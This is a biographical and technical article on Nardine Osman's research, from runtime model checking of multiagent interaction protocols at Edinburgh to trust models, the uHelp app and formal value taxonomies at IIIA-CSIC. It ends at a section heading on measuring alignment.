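# Nardine Osman: from verifying agent interactions at Edinburgh to value-aware AI at IIIA-CSIC

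## Doctoral work at Edinburgh: checking an interaction before joining it (2005–2008)

Nardine Osman is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), a centre of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) near Barcelona. She works on norms, trust and the formal representation of human values, and more recently on what she calls value-aware AI, meaning systems that understand a person's values, abide by them and use them to explain their own behaviour. Her doctorate at the University of Edinburgh dealt with the narrower problem of how a program can tell whether it is safe to interact with software it has not encountered before.

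### Agents, protocols and model checking

In this field, an agent is a program or person that makes its own decisions within a shared system. A multiagent system contains several interacting agents, none of which controls the whole. In an online auction, for example, the auctioneer and the bidders each pursue their own goals, but they need a common description of who may send which message, and when. Osman calls such a description an interaction model, also known as a protocol.

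In an open system, agents come and go, and new protocols keep appearing. Osman (2008), in *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions*, starts with an agent that encounters an unfamiliar protocol and unfamiliar partners. The agent can hardly trust them automatically, and if it has to ask its human user every time, there is not much point in having it. So before it joins, it must work out for itself whether this interaction with these partners would break any of its own requirements.

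She used model checking for this, a technique developed in the 1980s for verifying hardware. A model checker takes a description of a system (its possible states and the moves between them) and a property, such as "every payment leads to a receipt", and automatically determines whether the system has that property. It can rule out an error that ordinary testing might miss, since testing tries only some inputs. However, the description must be finite, and there can be too many states to fit in the computer's memory, which researchers call the state-space explosion problem.

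Other groups had already applied model checking to multiagent systems. Some checked the protocol alone. This is fast, and the results hold for any set of participants, but for that reason they cannot answer questions that depend on who takes part. A correct booking protocol still fails if the travel agent using it has no access to a hotel directory. Others checked the agents' internal specifications, usually their beliefs, desires and intentions. This allows much richer questions, but Osman thought it unrealistic in an open system. A bidder has no reason to reveal its bidding strategy. Even if an agent is willing to share its reasoning, that reasoning is mostly implicit in its code, and an outside verifier could not interpret it. Such specifications also rarely determine how a conversation will go, so the checker has to explore an enormous number of permissible conversations.

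Osman (2005) proposed a solution in *Run-Time Model Checking of Interaction and Deontic Models for Multi-Agent Systems*, the talk in which she presented her thesis proposal. She distinguished three kinds of rules that affect an interaction: rules for coordinating messages; rules about obligations, permissions and prohibitions; and rules internal to each agent. She proposed checking the first two kinds together and leaving out the third. Rules of the second kind, called deontic constraints, specify what an agent must, may, must not or cannot do, and agents often have good reason to publish them. For example, a bidder that keeps its top price secret may still want everybody to know that it can pay only by PayPal.

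Dave Robertson supervised the doctorate, and Chris Walton co-supervised it in the early years. Walton had published a method for checking protocols on their own. Osman, Robertson and Walton (2005) presented the combined approach at the European workshop EUMAS under the same title as the proposal talk. They reused the title for a three-page paper (2006) at AAMAS, the field's main international conference.

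### How MCID works

The resulting program, MCID, takes three inputs.

The interaction model is written in the Lightweight Coordination Calculus (LCC), a language that Robertson had published in 2004. An LCC protocol has a clause for each role, in which an agent can send a message, receive one, take on a further role, or do nothing visible while it computes. The words "then", "or" and "par" (for parallel) join these steps, and an arrow attaches a condition that the agent in the role has to satisfy. Agents exercise their autonomy in satisfying these conditions. For example, the protocol requires a customer to select a flight, and the customer's own program decides which one. Agents execute LCC directly, so MCID checks the same text that they will run, and nobody risks introducing an error by translating the protocol into another language.

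Osman designed a small language for the deontic constraints, with two predicates, *must* and *can*, each with a plus or minus sign and an optional condition. She defined their meaning by the paths an interaction can take. An action is permitted if it occurs on at least one path, obligatory if on every path, and forbidden if on none.

The last input is a list of properties in the µ-calculus, a temporal logic, that is, a logic for statements about what can or will happen as a process runs. Because Osman had defined the deontic terms by paths, MCID can translate each constraint into this logic mechanically. Permission for an action *a* becomes

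$$\mu X.\ \langle a\rangle \mathrm{tt} \lor \langle -\rangle X$$

which reads: either *a* can happen now, or something can happen after which this same formula holds. The symbol µ requires the recursion to end at some point, so *a* must really be reachable. Prohibition becomes

$$\nu X.\ [a]\mathrm{ff} \land [-]X$$

meaning that *a* cannot happen now and that, whatever does happen, the same holds afterwards; ν allows this to go on for ever. If the condition on a constraint fails, MCID demands the opposite, so that a permission with an unmet condition turns into a prohibition. Osman notes that other readings would be acceptable.

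After the translation, MCID checks a single list of temporal properties one by one. For each property, it starts at the interaction's initial state and generates later states from the LCC clauses only as needed, which is called local model checking. If a property forbids payment and the first move is a payment, the search ends after one state. Loops could keep the search from ending, for example if a customer whose card fails can retry forever. MCID therefore runs on XSB, a version of the logic programming language Prolog that stores earlier results in tables, so that it visits each state only once per property and always finishes if the state graph is finite. The result is true or false. Many model checkers also return a counterexample, a trace of how the property was violated, but Osman left this out because an agent choosing between interactions mostly needs the verdict, unlike a designer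 looking for a bug.

The checker is fewer than 200 lines of Prolog and runs on XSB, which needs about 20 megabytes. Osman built it by stripping down and reworking an existing checker called XMC.

### Booking a trip

Osman's main example adapts a travel scenario from the World Wide Web Consortium. A customer sends travel dates and a destination to a travel agent. The agent queries the airlines and returns a list of flights. Once the customer has chosen a flight, the agent does the same for hotels, then sends a bill. The customer pays, and a credit card service verifies the payment. The customer then receives a booking confirmation or, if the booking fails, a reason for the failure and the choice to retry or quit.

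There are also four deontic constraints. The hotel directory admits only travel agents who belong to a student travel association. The customer can pay only if it is a client of the credit card service. The customer can encrypt its payment details only with OpenPGP. The travel agent requires the card service to identify itself with an X.509 certificate.

Now suppose a broker is assembling a team for the customer and picks a travel agent outside the association. The condition on the directory's constraint fails, so the permission to query the directory becomes a prohibition. But the protocol includes a step in which the travel agent queries it, so MCID returns false and the broker knows it needs a different travel agent. Checking the protocol alone would not have revealed this problem, because there is nothing wrong with the protocol.

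Osman also checked two properties of the protocol itself. The demand that every payment leads to a booking confirmation fails, as it should, because payments can bounce. The weaker demand that every payment leads to a confirmation or a reason for failure holds. She ran the tests with six agents (two of them airlines) on a 2 GHz Intel Core 2 machine:

| Check | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
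| Hotel directory open to members only | 0.036 | 2.342 |
| Customer belongs to the card service | 0.048 | 2.342 |
| OpenPGP encryption only | 0.004 | 0.137 |
| Card service has an X.509 certificate | 0.044 | 1.999 |
| Payment always brings a confirmation | 0.064 | 2.518 |
| Payment brings a confirmation or a reason | 0.064 | 2.772 |

An agent could wait that long before joining. Osman did not compare these times with other checkers', arguing that the inputs differ too much for a meaningful comparison. The times are therefore evidence that checking at the moment of joining is feasible in a small case, but not that MCID is faster than other checkers.

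### Trust in an auction

Osman then applied the same method to trust, which she treats as deciding whom to interact with, when, and how. She thought no single trust mechanism suits every situation. Someone buying a £12 CD may be content with the seller's ratings, but someone buying a £600 guitar might want to know whether the seller's friends wrote them. So each agent has its own trust constraints, written in a second small language, which can apply to either the other agents or the protocol. MCID translates these constraints as before. For instance, distrusting an agent means requiring that it never acts in the interaction.

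The example is a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. One constraint rejects any protocol that can deadlock. Two others concern an auctioneer with a record of bad deliveries. A bidder who distrusts the auctioneer over one kind of disc infers that it should also distrust the auctioneer over another. Another constraint accepts an auctioneer only if it has more than 50 ratings, with over 70% of all its ratings and over 90% of the latest 20 positive.

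The remaining constraint, and by far the most interesting, is that the protocol should give bidders no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them. Osman reduced it to six cases. If the rival bids below the bidder's true valuation *V*, the bidder can bid *V* and win, bid less and still win, or bid less and lose. If the rival bids above *V*, the bidder can bid *V* and lose, bid more and still lose, or bid more and win. MCID runs all six cases and compares prices. The protocol satisfies Osman's constraint if *Y* ≥ *X* and *Z* ≥ *X*, where *X* is the price of an honest win, *Y* the price of a win by underbidding, and *Z* the price of a win by overbidding.

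The second-price auction passes the check because a bidder who wins by underbidding still pays the rival's bid, the same price as with an honest bid, and one who wins only by overbidding pays more than the item is worth. If winners paid their own bids, underbidding would make *Y* smaller than *X* and the check would fail. The condition on *Z* looks too loose. A bidder who would have lost with an honest bid gains from overbidding whenever *Z* is below *V*, so the condition should be *Z* ≥ *V*. Osman mentions this version as an option, but the code in her appendix uses the looser one. Both give the same result for the second-price auction.

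With one auctioneer and two bidders, this check took 0.204 seconds and used 14.052 MB, more than the other four checks because it combines six properties into one. The others each took between 0.010 and 0.021 seconds and used less than 1.4 MB. Osman argues that the results hold for any larger number of bidders, because only the highest rival bid matters to a bidder's strategy.

### A simulated flood

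The most demanding test came from OpenKnowledge, a three-year project with partners in Edinburgh, Amsterdam, Barcelona, Trento and Southampton and at the Open University. It aimed to let agents find and share LCC protocols with little effort. One of its testbeds simulated the emergency response to a flood. In Osman's scenario, a coordinator asks firefighters and civilians to move somewhere or to transport people and objects. They need a passable route, and an agent that doesn't know one has to start another interaction in the middle of the first, with a route service or other agents that might know.

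Osman used MCID in two ways here. In the online use, an agent checks each protocol just before joining it. A civilian might agree to transport the neighbours only if it has a suitable vehicle and the work fits within the time it can spare from its own family. The coordinator requires a guarantee that everyone will report back. In Osman's example run, these checks succeed and the interaction begins. An agent that lacks a route then pauses the interaction and considers asking its peers, but it needs more than one answer and the peer protocol stops at the first, so it uses the route service instead.

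An engineer checks the whole mesh of protocols offline, in advance. To establish that every requested action eventually happens, MCID must first find a protocol guaranteed to deliver a route. It rejects asking peers, which always ends but may produce no answer, and accepts the route service.

| Check | Use | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has a suitable vehicle | online | 0.000 | 0.001 |
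| Actions fit the agent's time limit | online | 1.608 | 91.884 |
| Every request brings back a result | online | 1.772 | 169.097 |
| Asking peers collects several answers | online | 0.004 | 0.181 |
| Every requested action happens | offline | 1.680 | 163.895 |
| Asking peers always ends | offline | 0.200 | 1.681 |
| Asking peers always brings an answer | offline | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Route service interaction always ends | offline | 0.004 | 0.098 |
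| Route service always replies | offline | 0.000 | 0.041 |

A delay of under two seconds is still tolerable, although it also holds up the other agents in a paused interaction. Memory is a bigger concern, because the heaviest check here needs about sixty times as much as the heaviest one in the travel scenario. Osman suggests that an agent short of memory could send its request to a verification service, but concedes that the agent would then have to trust it.

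The last row also has a problem, because its property requires only a reply. When the route service fails to find a route, the protocol has it send back an empty list, which counts as a reply. MCID can therefore check the property correctly and still certify that the goal of getting a route is guaranteed when a firefighter may end up with none.

### Limits

Osman stresses the obstacle of writing the properties. Verification is automatic, but a person has to specify by hand what to verify. She thought it implausible that agents would soon construct properties from scratch, and hoped they might pick them from shared collections and adapt them. Even reuse is awkward. Her truth-telling check is written for a message called *win* with two parts, so an auction that announces its winner in another form needs a mapping between the two.

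Someone must also know how many agents to include. A model checker handles one finite group of agents at a time, and the claim that two bidders are enough to represent any number depends on an argument made outside MCID. Osman assumes that the designer supplies the minimum number for each property, and admits that finding it is not always trivial and may require a proof.

She had not established how large a system the checker could handle, and called for a comprehensive study of realistic scenarios to find out. The code has one fixed limit, which stops it sending further messages once 50 are waiting. MCID checks every constraint and rejects the interaction if any fails, rather than resolving conflicts between them. In effect, this gives prohibitions precedence over permissions. Answering questions about how agents' beliefs change during an interaction would need an additional layer, which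 she left for future work.

Another difficulty is that MCID takes an agent's constraints as given, whether the agent declared them or others learned them from experience. If a seller falsely claims that it can accept a certain kind of payment, the check will pass but the deal will fail. Trust constraints help somewhat, since an agent can refuse partners with a poor record, but someone must have collected that record, and Osman had not yet connected MCID to a working reputation system.

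In her acknowledgements, Osman thanks Carles Sierra for his comments on one of her early papers and for his support in the last months of writing. He later became a regular collaborator in Barcelona.

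## Barcelona: trust, mutual help and the first work on values (2008–2021)

After her doctorate, Osman moved to IIIA-CSIC, on the campus of the Autonomous University of Barcelona in Bellaterra. Neither the date of the move nor her first job title there is public. The earliest dated evidence of her affiliation is a paper from the 2010 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. She wrote it with Jordi Sabater-Mir and Carles Sierra, the colleague she had thanked in her thesis. In 2002, Sabater-Mir and Sierra had published ReGreT, a reputation model that draws on the social relations between agents. Sierra co-wrote every paper of Osman's discussed below.

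Her thesis had taken agents' ratings of each other as given. In Barcelona she studied where such information comes from and what to do when it is scarce.

### Opinions about parts and wholes

If a reader liked nine chapters of a book, the tenth is probably good too. In *Propagation of Opinions in Structural Graphs*, Osman, Sierra and Sabater-Mir turned this kind of guess into an algorithm. It works on a graph whose "is part of" links connect sections to papers and papers to conference proceedings. An opinion is a probability distribution over grades such as poor, good, very good and excellent.

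When a reader has not rated an item, the algorithm infers an opinion from the item's parts and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. A part the reader has rated has reliability 1, an unrated part with no parts of its own has 0, and any other part has the average reliability of its parts. So if a reader has rated nine of a book's ten chapters, the inferred opinion of the book has reliability 0.9. If the reader has rated neither an item nor anything within it, the item inherits the opinion of whatever it belongs to, much as people assume a paper in a good journal is good. Opinions also fade with time, first towards the inherited opinion and then, much more slowly, towards no opinion at all.

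To test this, Osman and her co-authors simulated a conference series with 60 papers. They derived a starting opinion of each paper from its authors' h-indexes (a measure based on citations), ran the algorithm, and compared the opinion of each author before and after. The difference was mostly small, but for some authors with very high h-indexes it exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test checks consistency, but it doesn't show whether an inferred opinion matches what a reader would think after reading the paper.

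### Marking with help from classmates

The later paper *Trust-Based Community Assessment* (Gutierrez, Osman and colleagues, 2015) had real people to compare its results against. It considers a teacher with too many assignments to mark. The teacher marks a few, the students mark some of each other's, and a program called COMAS estimates the marks the teacher would have given the rest. COMAS is designed to match this particular teacher's opinion, whereas most earlier peer-marking systems looked for a consensus.

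COMAS first measures how far two people agree on an assignment they have both marked. If there are *n* criteria, each with a maximum mark of λ, the similarity of their marks is

$$\mathrm{sim} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - m'_i|}{n\lambda}$$

Direct trust between two people is the average similarity over all the assignments they share. If the teacher and a student share none, COMAS looks for chains of people connecting them in which each neighbouring pair shares an assignment. It multiplies the trust values along each chain and takes the chain with the highest product.

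In the paper's example, the maximum is 10 and there are two criteria. The teacher gives exercise 1 the marks (5, 5) and a student, Dave, gives it (6, 6), so their trust is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Dave then gives exercise 2 only (2, 2), but another student, Patricia, gives it (8, 8). Trust between those two is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4, and the teacher's indirect trust in Patricia is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The estimated mark for exercise 2 is the trust-weighted average:

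$$\frac{0.9 \times 2 + 0.36 \times 8}{0.9 + 0.36} \approx 3.7$$

COMAS can also give trusted students more influence by raising the trust values to a power. With the power of 3 used in the experiments, the estimate drops to about 2.4. This estimate relies heavily on Dave, although he and the teacher have only one assignment in common. Gutierrez and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest requiring a minimum number of shared assignments.

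They tried COMAS on two English classes at a secondary school in L'Hospitalet, near Barcelona, where students made 168 assessments of 71 assignments. They gave the program four of the teacher's marks and used the rest to measure its error. They compared it with collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products liked by people with similar tastes. When a method could not produce a mark, they used a default from the middle of the scale.

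| With all student assessments included | Collaborative filtering | COMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of marks produced | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| Error, counting default marks (0 to 1) | 0.356 | 0.267 |
| Error, leaving out default marks (0 to 1) | 0.200 | 0.200 |

In the classroom, the chains let COMAS mark far more assignments, but its marks were no more accurate. It was more accurate in a simulation with 100 students who each marked five assignments on average. Its error without default marks was 0.163, against 0.223 for collaborative filtering. The simulated students differed from their teacher about as much as the real ones had, but the simulation is still weaker evidence than a real class that did that much marking.

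A single trust value also doesn't show how two people disagree. A student who always marks one point too high is useful once the teacher knows about the bias. *Personalised Automated Assessments* (Gutierrez, Osman and colleagues, 2016) therefore replaces the single value with a probability distribution over differences in marks. The model also estimates how uncertain each result is and suggests which assignment the teacher should mark next.

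### uHelp

Trust matters more when the task is to collect a child from school. *u-Help* (Koster, Madrenas and colleagues, 2012), which Osman and Sierra co-wrote, describes an iPhone app for finding help among friends and friends of friends. *uHelp* (Osman, Rosell and colleagues, 2023) gives a full account of the later version for Apple and Android phones.

A parent who is stuck at work describes the task and sets how trustworthy a helper must be and how many steps away they can be in the network of friends. The app sends the request to each friend who meets these limits, then to their friends, and so on, stopping along any path where trust falls below the minimum or the step limit is reached. Anyone who receives the request can volunteer, and the parent chooses one volunteer and rates them afterwards.

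Suppose the parent requires a trust level of 0.8 and accepts friends of friends. She trusts Anna at 0.9, and Anna trusts Ben at 0.85. The 2012 design multiplied these values to get 0.765, so Ben would not hear about the request. The later app takes the lowest value on the path, 0.85, and asks him. This finds more volunteers, but trust no longer falls with distance as long as each person trusts the next enough. Koster and colleagues had themselves noted that people probably trust a friend's friend considerably less than the friend.

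Trust in uHelp also depends on the task. Somebody who has never babysat for the parent may have cooked for her children. Since cooking is part of babysitting, the 2012 design used the algorithm for parts and wholes to carry the cooking rating over to babysitting. It also considered the child's age, because a meal for a baby differs from one for a teenager. The later app has a much simpler version, in which two tasks are either similar or not.

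The developers worked with the Catalan federation of single-parent families. At an early meeting, eighteen parents from Barcelona liked the idea, finding it more private than posting to an existing WhatsApp group and less work than picking recipients by hand. But when they got the finished app, they had trouble understanding how requests spread and needed reminding. They then used it for a month in 2016. The developers tracked the numbers of users, requests and completed tasks, but Osman and colleagues don't report these figures, so it is hard to tell how often parents found help. They report only that the interface had to become more intuitive. CSIC's *uHelp* (2024) still offers the software to partners for licensing or joint development.

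### From a community's rules to its values

Koster and colleagues also aimed, in the longer term, to let a community change the app's rules as its needs changed. Researchers on multiagent systems use the term "norms" for rules that govern behaviour in a group. For example, a norm that keeps requests among close friends protects privacy, but a newcomer with few friends may get no help. To choose between norms, members have to know what they want the norms to achieve. They need to discuss their values, which are abstract concepts such as fairness or privacy that guide behaviour and whose exact meaning varies with context.

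This became the subject of AppPhil, a project that used uHelp as its case study. It combined a philosophical analysis of the values that the app's norms promote with a search for a formal language in which users could discuss those norms. The other two projects of these years were CIMBVAL, on bringing values into the coordination of social networks of people and software, and WeNet, subtitled "The Internet of Us". Osman (2025) gives the following details in the project list on her website:

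| Project | Dates | Sum | Funder | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMBVAL | January 2018 – December 2020 | €89,298 | European Commission (but see below) | Principal investigator |
| AppPhil | April 2018 – April 2021 | €86,238 | RecerCaixa | Co-principal investigator |
| WeNet | January 2019 – June 2023 | €3.9 million | European Commission | Principal investigator |

Two entries differ from other sources. In the acknowledgements of the 2021 paper described next, Osman and her co-authors thank the Spanish government for funding CIMBVAL under grant TIN2017-89758-R. This attribution is more likely to be right, since the grant number has the same form as that of a Spanish ministry grant that Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge in their 2015 paper. IIIA-CSIC's project page, *Applied Philosophy for the Value-Based Design of Social Network Apps (AppPhil)*, lists only Osman as principal investigator.

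### A formula for value alignment

All three projects supported a paper by Sierra, Osman, Pablo Noriega, Sabater-Mir and Antoni Perelló-Moragues on measuring value alignment, the degree to which behaviour, or the norms behind it, promotes given values. *Value alignment* (2021) starts from the idea that a value is a preference over states of the world. For example, someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state in which both earn the same. Sierra and colleagues wrote the paper for a workshop at AAMAS 2019, and the online version dates from 2021.

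The model describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. For an agent α and a value *v*, the preference Prf(*s*, *s′*) is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive if α considers *s′* better than *s* with respect to *v*, and negative if α considers it worse. A norm changes what actions lead to. Without taxes, payday adds a worker's full salary to their money, but under a norm that imposes a 20% tax, it adds only 80%.

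To find out how well a norm *n* is aligned with *v*, one applies the norm, follows every path that the world can then take, and averages the preference over all the steps:

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\ \sum_{d=1}^{\mathrm{length}(p)} \mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}\big(p_I[d],\, p_F[d]\big)}{\sum_{p} \mathrm{length}(p)}$$

Here *p* runs over the paths, and *p_I*[*d*] and *p_F*[*d*] are the states before and after step *d*. A positive result means the norm tends to lead to preferred states. There are usually too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues propose sampling some at random and limiting their length.

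Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other nothing. A state consists of the players' accumulated gains, *x* and *y*. One way to define a preference for equality is to take the gap between the players as a share of the larger total, and see how much it falls:

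$$\mathrm{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{|x-y|}{\max\{x,y\}} - \frac{|x'-y'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}$$

The paper compares three norms. The first has no tax. The second is an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. The third is a flat tax of one third. Suppose α already has 10 and β has 5, so the gap is 5/10 = 0.5. They then play one more round in which all four outcomes are equally likely. Each cell below shows the new totals and the resulting preference.

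| Outcome | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (16, 11): +0.188 | (13, 8): +0.115 | (14, 9): +0.143 |
| Only β defects | (10, 14): +0.214 | (10, 9): +0.400 | (10, 11): +0.409 |
| Only α defects | (19, 5): −0.237 | (14, 5): −0.143 | (16, 5): −0.188 |
| Both defect | (13, 8): +0.115 | (13, 8): +0.115 | (12, 7): +0.083 |
| **Alignment (average)** | **+0.070** | **+0.122** | **+0.112** |

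The incremental tax aligns best with equality here, mainly because it does well when only one player defects. In the paper, relative alignment is one norm's score minus another's, and it is 0.052 for the incremental tax over no tax.

Sierra and colleagues ran 20,000 random games of ten rounds for each norm. The incremental tax again scored best for equality, as defined above, provided that one player always made the same move. When both players chose at random, the norms scored about the same, because neither player stayed ahead for long. An agent that cared only about its own gain never ranked a tax above no tax.

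The formula measures improvement, so a norm gets no credit for keeping things good. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023), which adapted the model at Oxford, gives the example of a self-driving car. The norm "always drive slowly" scores 0 for safety because the car starts out safe and stays that way, while "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a norm that had no effect on an unsafe car would also score 0. With the equality measure above, two players who start out equal can never produce a positive score, however fair the norm.

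The model also gives every path and every step equal weight, although people don't choose their actions at random. Sierra and colleagues suggest using real probabilities where they are available. They leave open how to combine preferences across several people or several values. The order in which these are combined doesn't matter with simple averages, but it can with other methods.

### Choosing norms in a tax game

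Once a norm has a score, a computer can search for norms with higher scores. Nieves Montes, who was already Osman's doctoral student or about to become one, developed this idea with Sierra. Montes and Sierra (2020) first applied the model to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and defined versions of two game theory concepts, Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality, that use values instead of payoffs.

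Their 2021 AAMAS paper, "Value-guided synthesis of parametric normative systems", then moved from assessing given norms to producing new ones. According to Osman's summary in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (2025), they tested their method in a taxation game, where it generated the norms that best promote values such as equality and fairness. They also used the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing the credit for a joint result, to work out how much each norm contributed. A third tool checks whether two values are compatible under the same norms.

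For all of this to work, someone must first supply a formula for each value. *Value alignment* says preferences should depend on properties of the states, such as equal pay or equal parental leave, but leaves the method for turning these properties into numbers to future work. Even so, *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* highlights *Value alignment* as an exception in a field that often uses such scores without defining them mathematically.

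Expressing a value as a formula is hard, even for a game with two numbers. Besides the definition of equality above, Sierra and colleagues wrote three other formulas for agents with different attitudes. One of these agents should favour personal gain "only if equality is not lower". Its formula takes half of α's proportional gain and subtracts half of β's. If α goes from 10 to 19 while β stays at 5, the result is +0.237, although the gap between them has grown from 50% to 74% of the larger total. The formula therefore gives a positive score to a change that the description rules out, and a program searching for the best norms would optimise for that score. Barez and Torr also count the encoding of values among the main obstacles, and add that nobody had yet tested their version of the model empirically. Osman's later work on value taxonomies addresses the encoding problem.

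## A formal model of human values and the idea of value-aware AI (2022–2026)

Osman and Mark d'Inverno of Goldsmiths, University of London, next developed a general structure for defining values. They presented it at AAMAS in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024). A longer paper, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), adds the algorithms and a detailed comparison with social psychology.

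They describe the model as the first formal proposal for representing human values in a computer. The 2021 paper on value alignment had already defined values mathematically, so the claim best fits the model's new parts, which are the importance of each value and the links between values.

### Why labels were not enough

Much earlier work in AI treated values as labels. A programmer might tag one plan "fair" and another "unfair", and the program would choose the first. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Montes, Osman and colleagues objected that such tags play no part in the agent's own reasoning. An agent with only tags cannot judge a situation that nobody has tagged.

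They proposed turning each value into a goal that depends on context. At work, gender equality might mean equal pay and promotion for equal work, while at home it might mean an even split of chores. An agent can meet such a goal to varying degrees. For economic equality, it could compute the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and act only when the index passes a threshold that reflects how important equality is to the agent.

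This gives a value a meaning in one context, but it doesn't record how the value's different meanings relate. Osman and d'Inverno wanted a structure that contains all these meanings, so that people can compare and argue about them.

Osman and d'Inverno based the general shape of their model on social psychology, especially the work of Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values is a common reference in the field. In 1987 Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky listed five features that recur in definitions of values: values are concepts or beliefs, concern desirable end states or behaviour, transcend specific situations, guide how people choose and judge, and are ranked by importance. Osman and d'Inverno's model includes the desirable end states, the guidance and the ranking. It also follows Schwartz in grouping specific values under more general ones.

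They disagree with his fixed list of ten universal values because they expect new communities and technologies to bring new values. They also only partly accept that values transcend situations. In their model, two communities can both care about fairness but mean different things by it.

### The value taxonomy

A value taxonomy is a graph *V* = (*N*, *E*, *I*), where *N* is a set of nodes, *E* is a set of arrows between them, and *I* is a function that gives each node an importance or leaves its importance undefined. The arrows run from general nodes to more specific ones and never form a loop.

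The graph has two types of node. A label node stands for an abstract concept such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A property node is a statement that a machine can check, such as "this member has offered help more often than she has asked for it". Property nodes can appear only at the bottom of the graph. A node may have several parents, so "equal treatment" can belong under both "social justice" and "equality".

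Schwartz asked people to rate each value from −1 (opposed to it) to 7 (of supreme importance). Osman and d'Inverno use a scale from −1 to 1 in their examples, which allows degrees of opposition as well as support.

Importance has to be coherent, meaning that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. If a person considers every specific form of fairness unimportant, the taxonomy can't rate fairness itself as very important. Osman and d'Inverno accept that people are not always this consistent, but think that AI systems can be and could help people to become more so. They set three requirements for the aggregation:

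- It is symmetric: the order of the children makes no difference.
- It is idempotent: if all the children have importance *i*, so does the parent.
- It is monotonic: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

The last two requirements already keep the parent between its least and most important child. To see why, let *m* be the lowest importance among the children and reduce all the others to *m*. By monotonicity the parent's importance cannot have risen, and by idempotence it is now exactly *m*, so it was at least *m* to begin with. The same argument with the highest importance gives the upper limit. Together with symmetry, this makes the aggregation an averaging operator. That class is broader than the ordinary average, since the median and even the minimum also meet all three requirements. Osman and d'Inverno choose the ordinary average for simplicity:

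$$I(n) = \frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{c \in X_n} I(c)$$

where *X_n* is the set of children of node *n*.

People will rarely rate every node, so Osman and d'Inverno provide an algorithm that calculates the missing ratings. If a parent has importance 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other child must have 0.4. If all the ratings are present but inconsistent, the algorithm reports an error and stops. The published version doesn't detect one kind of conflict. If a parent has 0.9 and one of its two children has 0.2, it would give the other child 1.6, which exceeds the maximum of 1.

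### Two meanings of fairness

The running example is uHelp, the app for finding help among friends of friends. For single parents in Barcelona, fairness meant balanced give and take: nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering it. The developers later discussed the app with a community whose volunteers support older people. There, the older members were supposed to ask freely without volunteering, so balanced give and take went against the community's values. Fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy has room for both:

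| Under "fairness" | More specific label | Checkable property |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | *p*₁: requests are in proportion to offers of help |
| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | *p*₂: requests are in proportion to the times the member was chosen to help |
| Fair treatment | Balanced division of labour | *p*₃: volunteers have nearly equal numbers of tasks |
| Fair treatment | Fitting reward | none yet |

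Osman and d'Inverno imagine that *p*₂ came first. Some members then volunteer repeatedly, but nobody chooses them, so the app stops them from asking for help. The engineers therefore add *p*₁, which counts offers instead. "Fitting reward" has no property yet, so a machine cannot evaluate it.

The formula for *p*₁ is upside down. Both papers, including a 2026 revision of the shorter one, require requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, which describes a member who asks for more than she offers. The formula for the degree to which a member satisfies the property has the same inversion. With *R* as the ratio, it is

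$$sd = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R-1}{\max R - 1} & \text{if } R > 1 \\[2mm] R - 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This matches the verbal description only if *R* is offers divided by requests. The three members below are invented, and the maximum of *R* is 5.

| Requests | Offers | Score as published | Score with the ratio turned over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −0.67 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | +0.50 | −0.67 |

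The slip is easy to fix, but like the 2021 formula that rewarded a growing gap between two players, it shows that a machine can check a property correctly and still promote the opposite of what people meant.

### Change over time and the values of groups

When a community brings a new idea of fairness, the nodes for that idea go into a general taxonomy, which only grows. Each context has its own version of the taxonomy, with the same nodes but different importances, and an importance of zero switches a node off. In the example, the community supporting older people gives *p*₁ and *p*₂ an importance of 0 and *p*₃ 0.9. The single parents also like the new idea and revise their version to 0.8 for *p*₁, 0 for *p*₂ and 0.7 for *p*₃.

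According to the paper, the labels above *p*₃ in the older people's version inherit its 0.9. They do if the reciprocity branch is removed before averaging. But the published algorithms average first and remove branches afterwards, only to make the display easier to read. Taken literally, they give fairness an importance of (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45, so a community that cares intensely about one kind of fairness appears to care only moderately about fairness. The problem arises because zero can mean either "this doesn't apply here" or "this applies but doesn't matter".

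The model also leaves the function that sets importances for a new context as a placeholder for future work. Members could supply the importances, or a program could learn them from similar contexts.

Each taxonomy belongs to a person or a group. Osman and d'Inverno also model what one person or group believes about another's values, and these beliefs may be wrong. A group's taxonomy describes the group as a whole and need not match any member's. How a group decides on its taxonomy depends on the setting. A company might set the values of a robot it sells, a hospital might leave the decision to an elected board, and uHelp's members might vote.

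Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues had developed a way to combine individuals' ratings of how important each value is, which can favour either the greatest total satisfaction or the fairest distribution of it. A group whose members' taxonomies contain different nodes would also need a way to merge whole taxonomies. Osman and d'Inverno list this as an open problem, along with developing methods that let members negotiate a shared taxonomy. A member who finds the group's taxonomy too far from her own values might leave.

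### Measuring alignment

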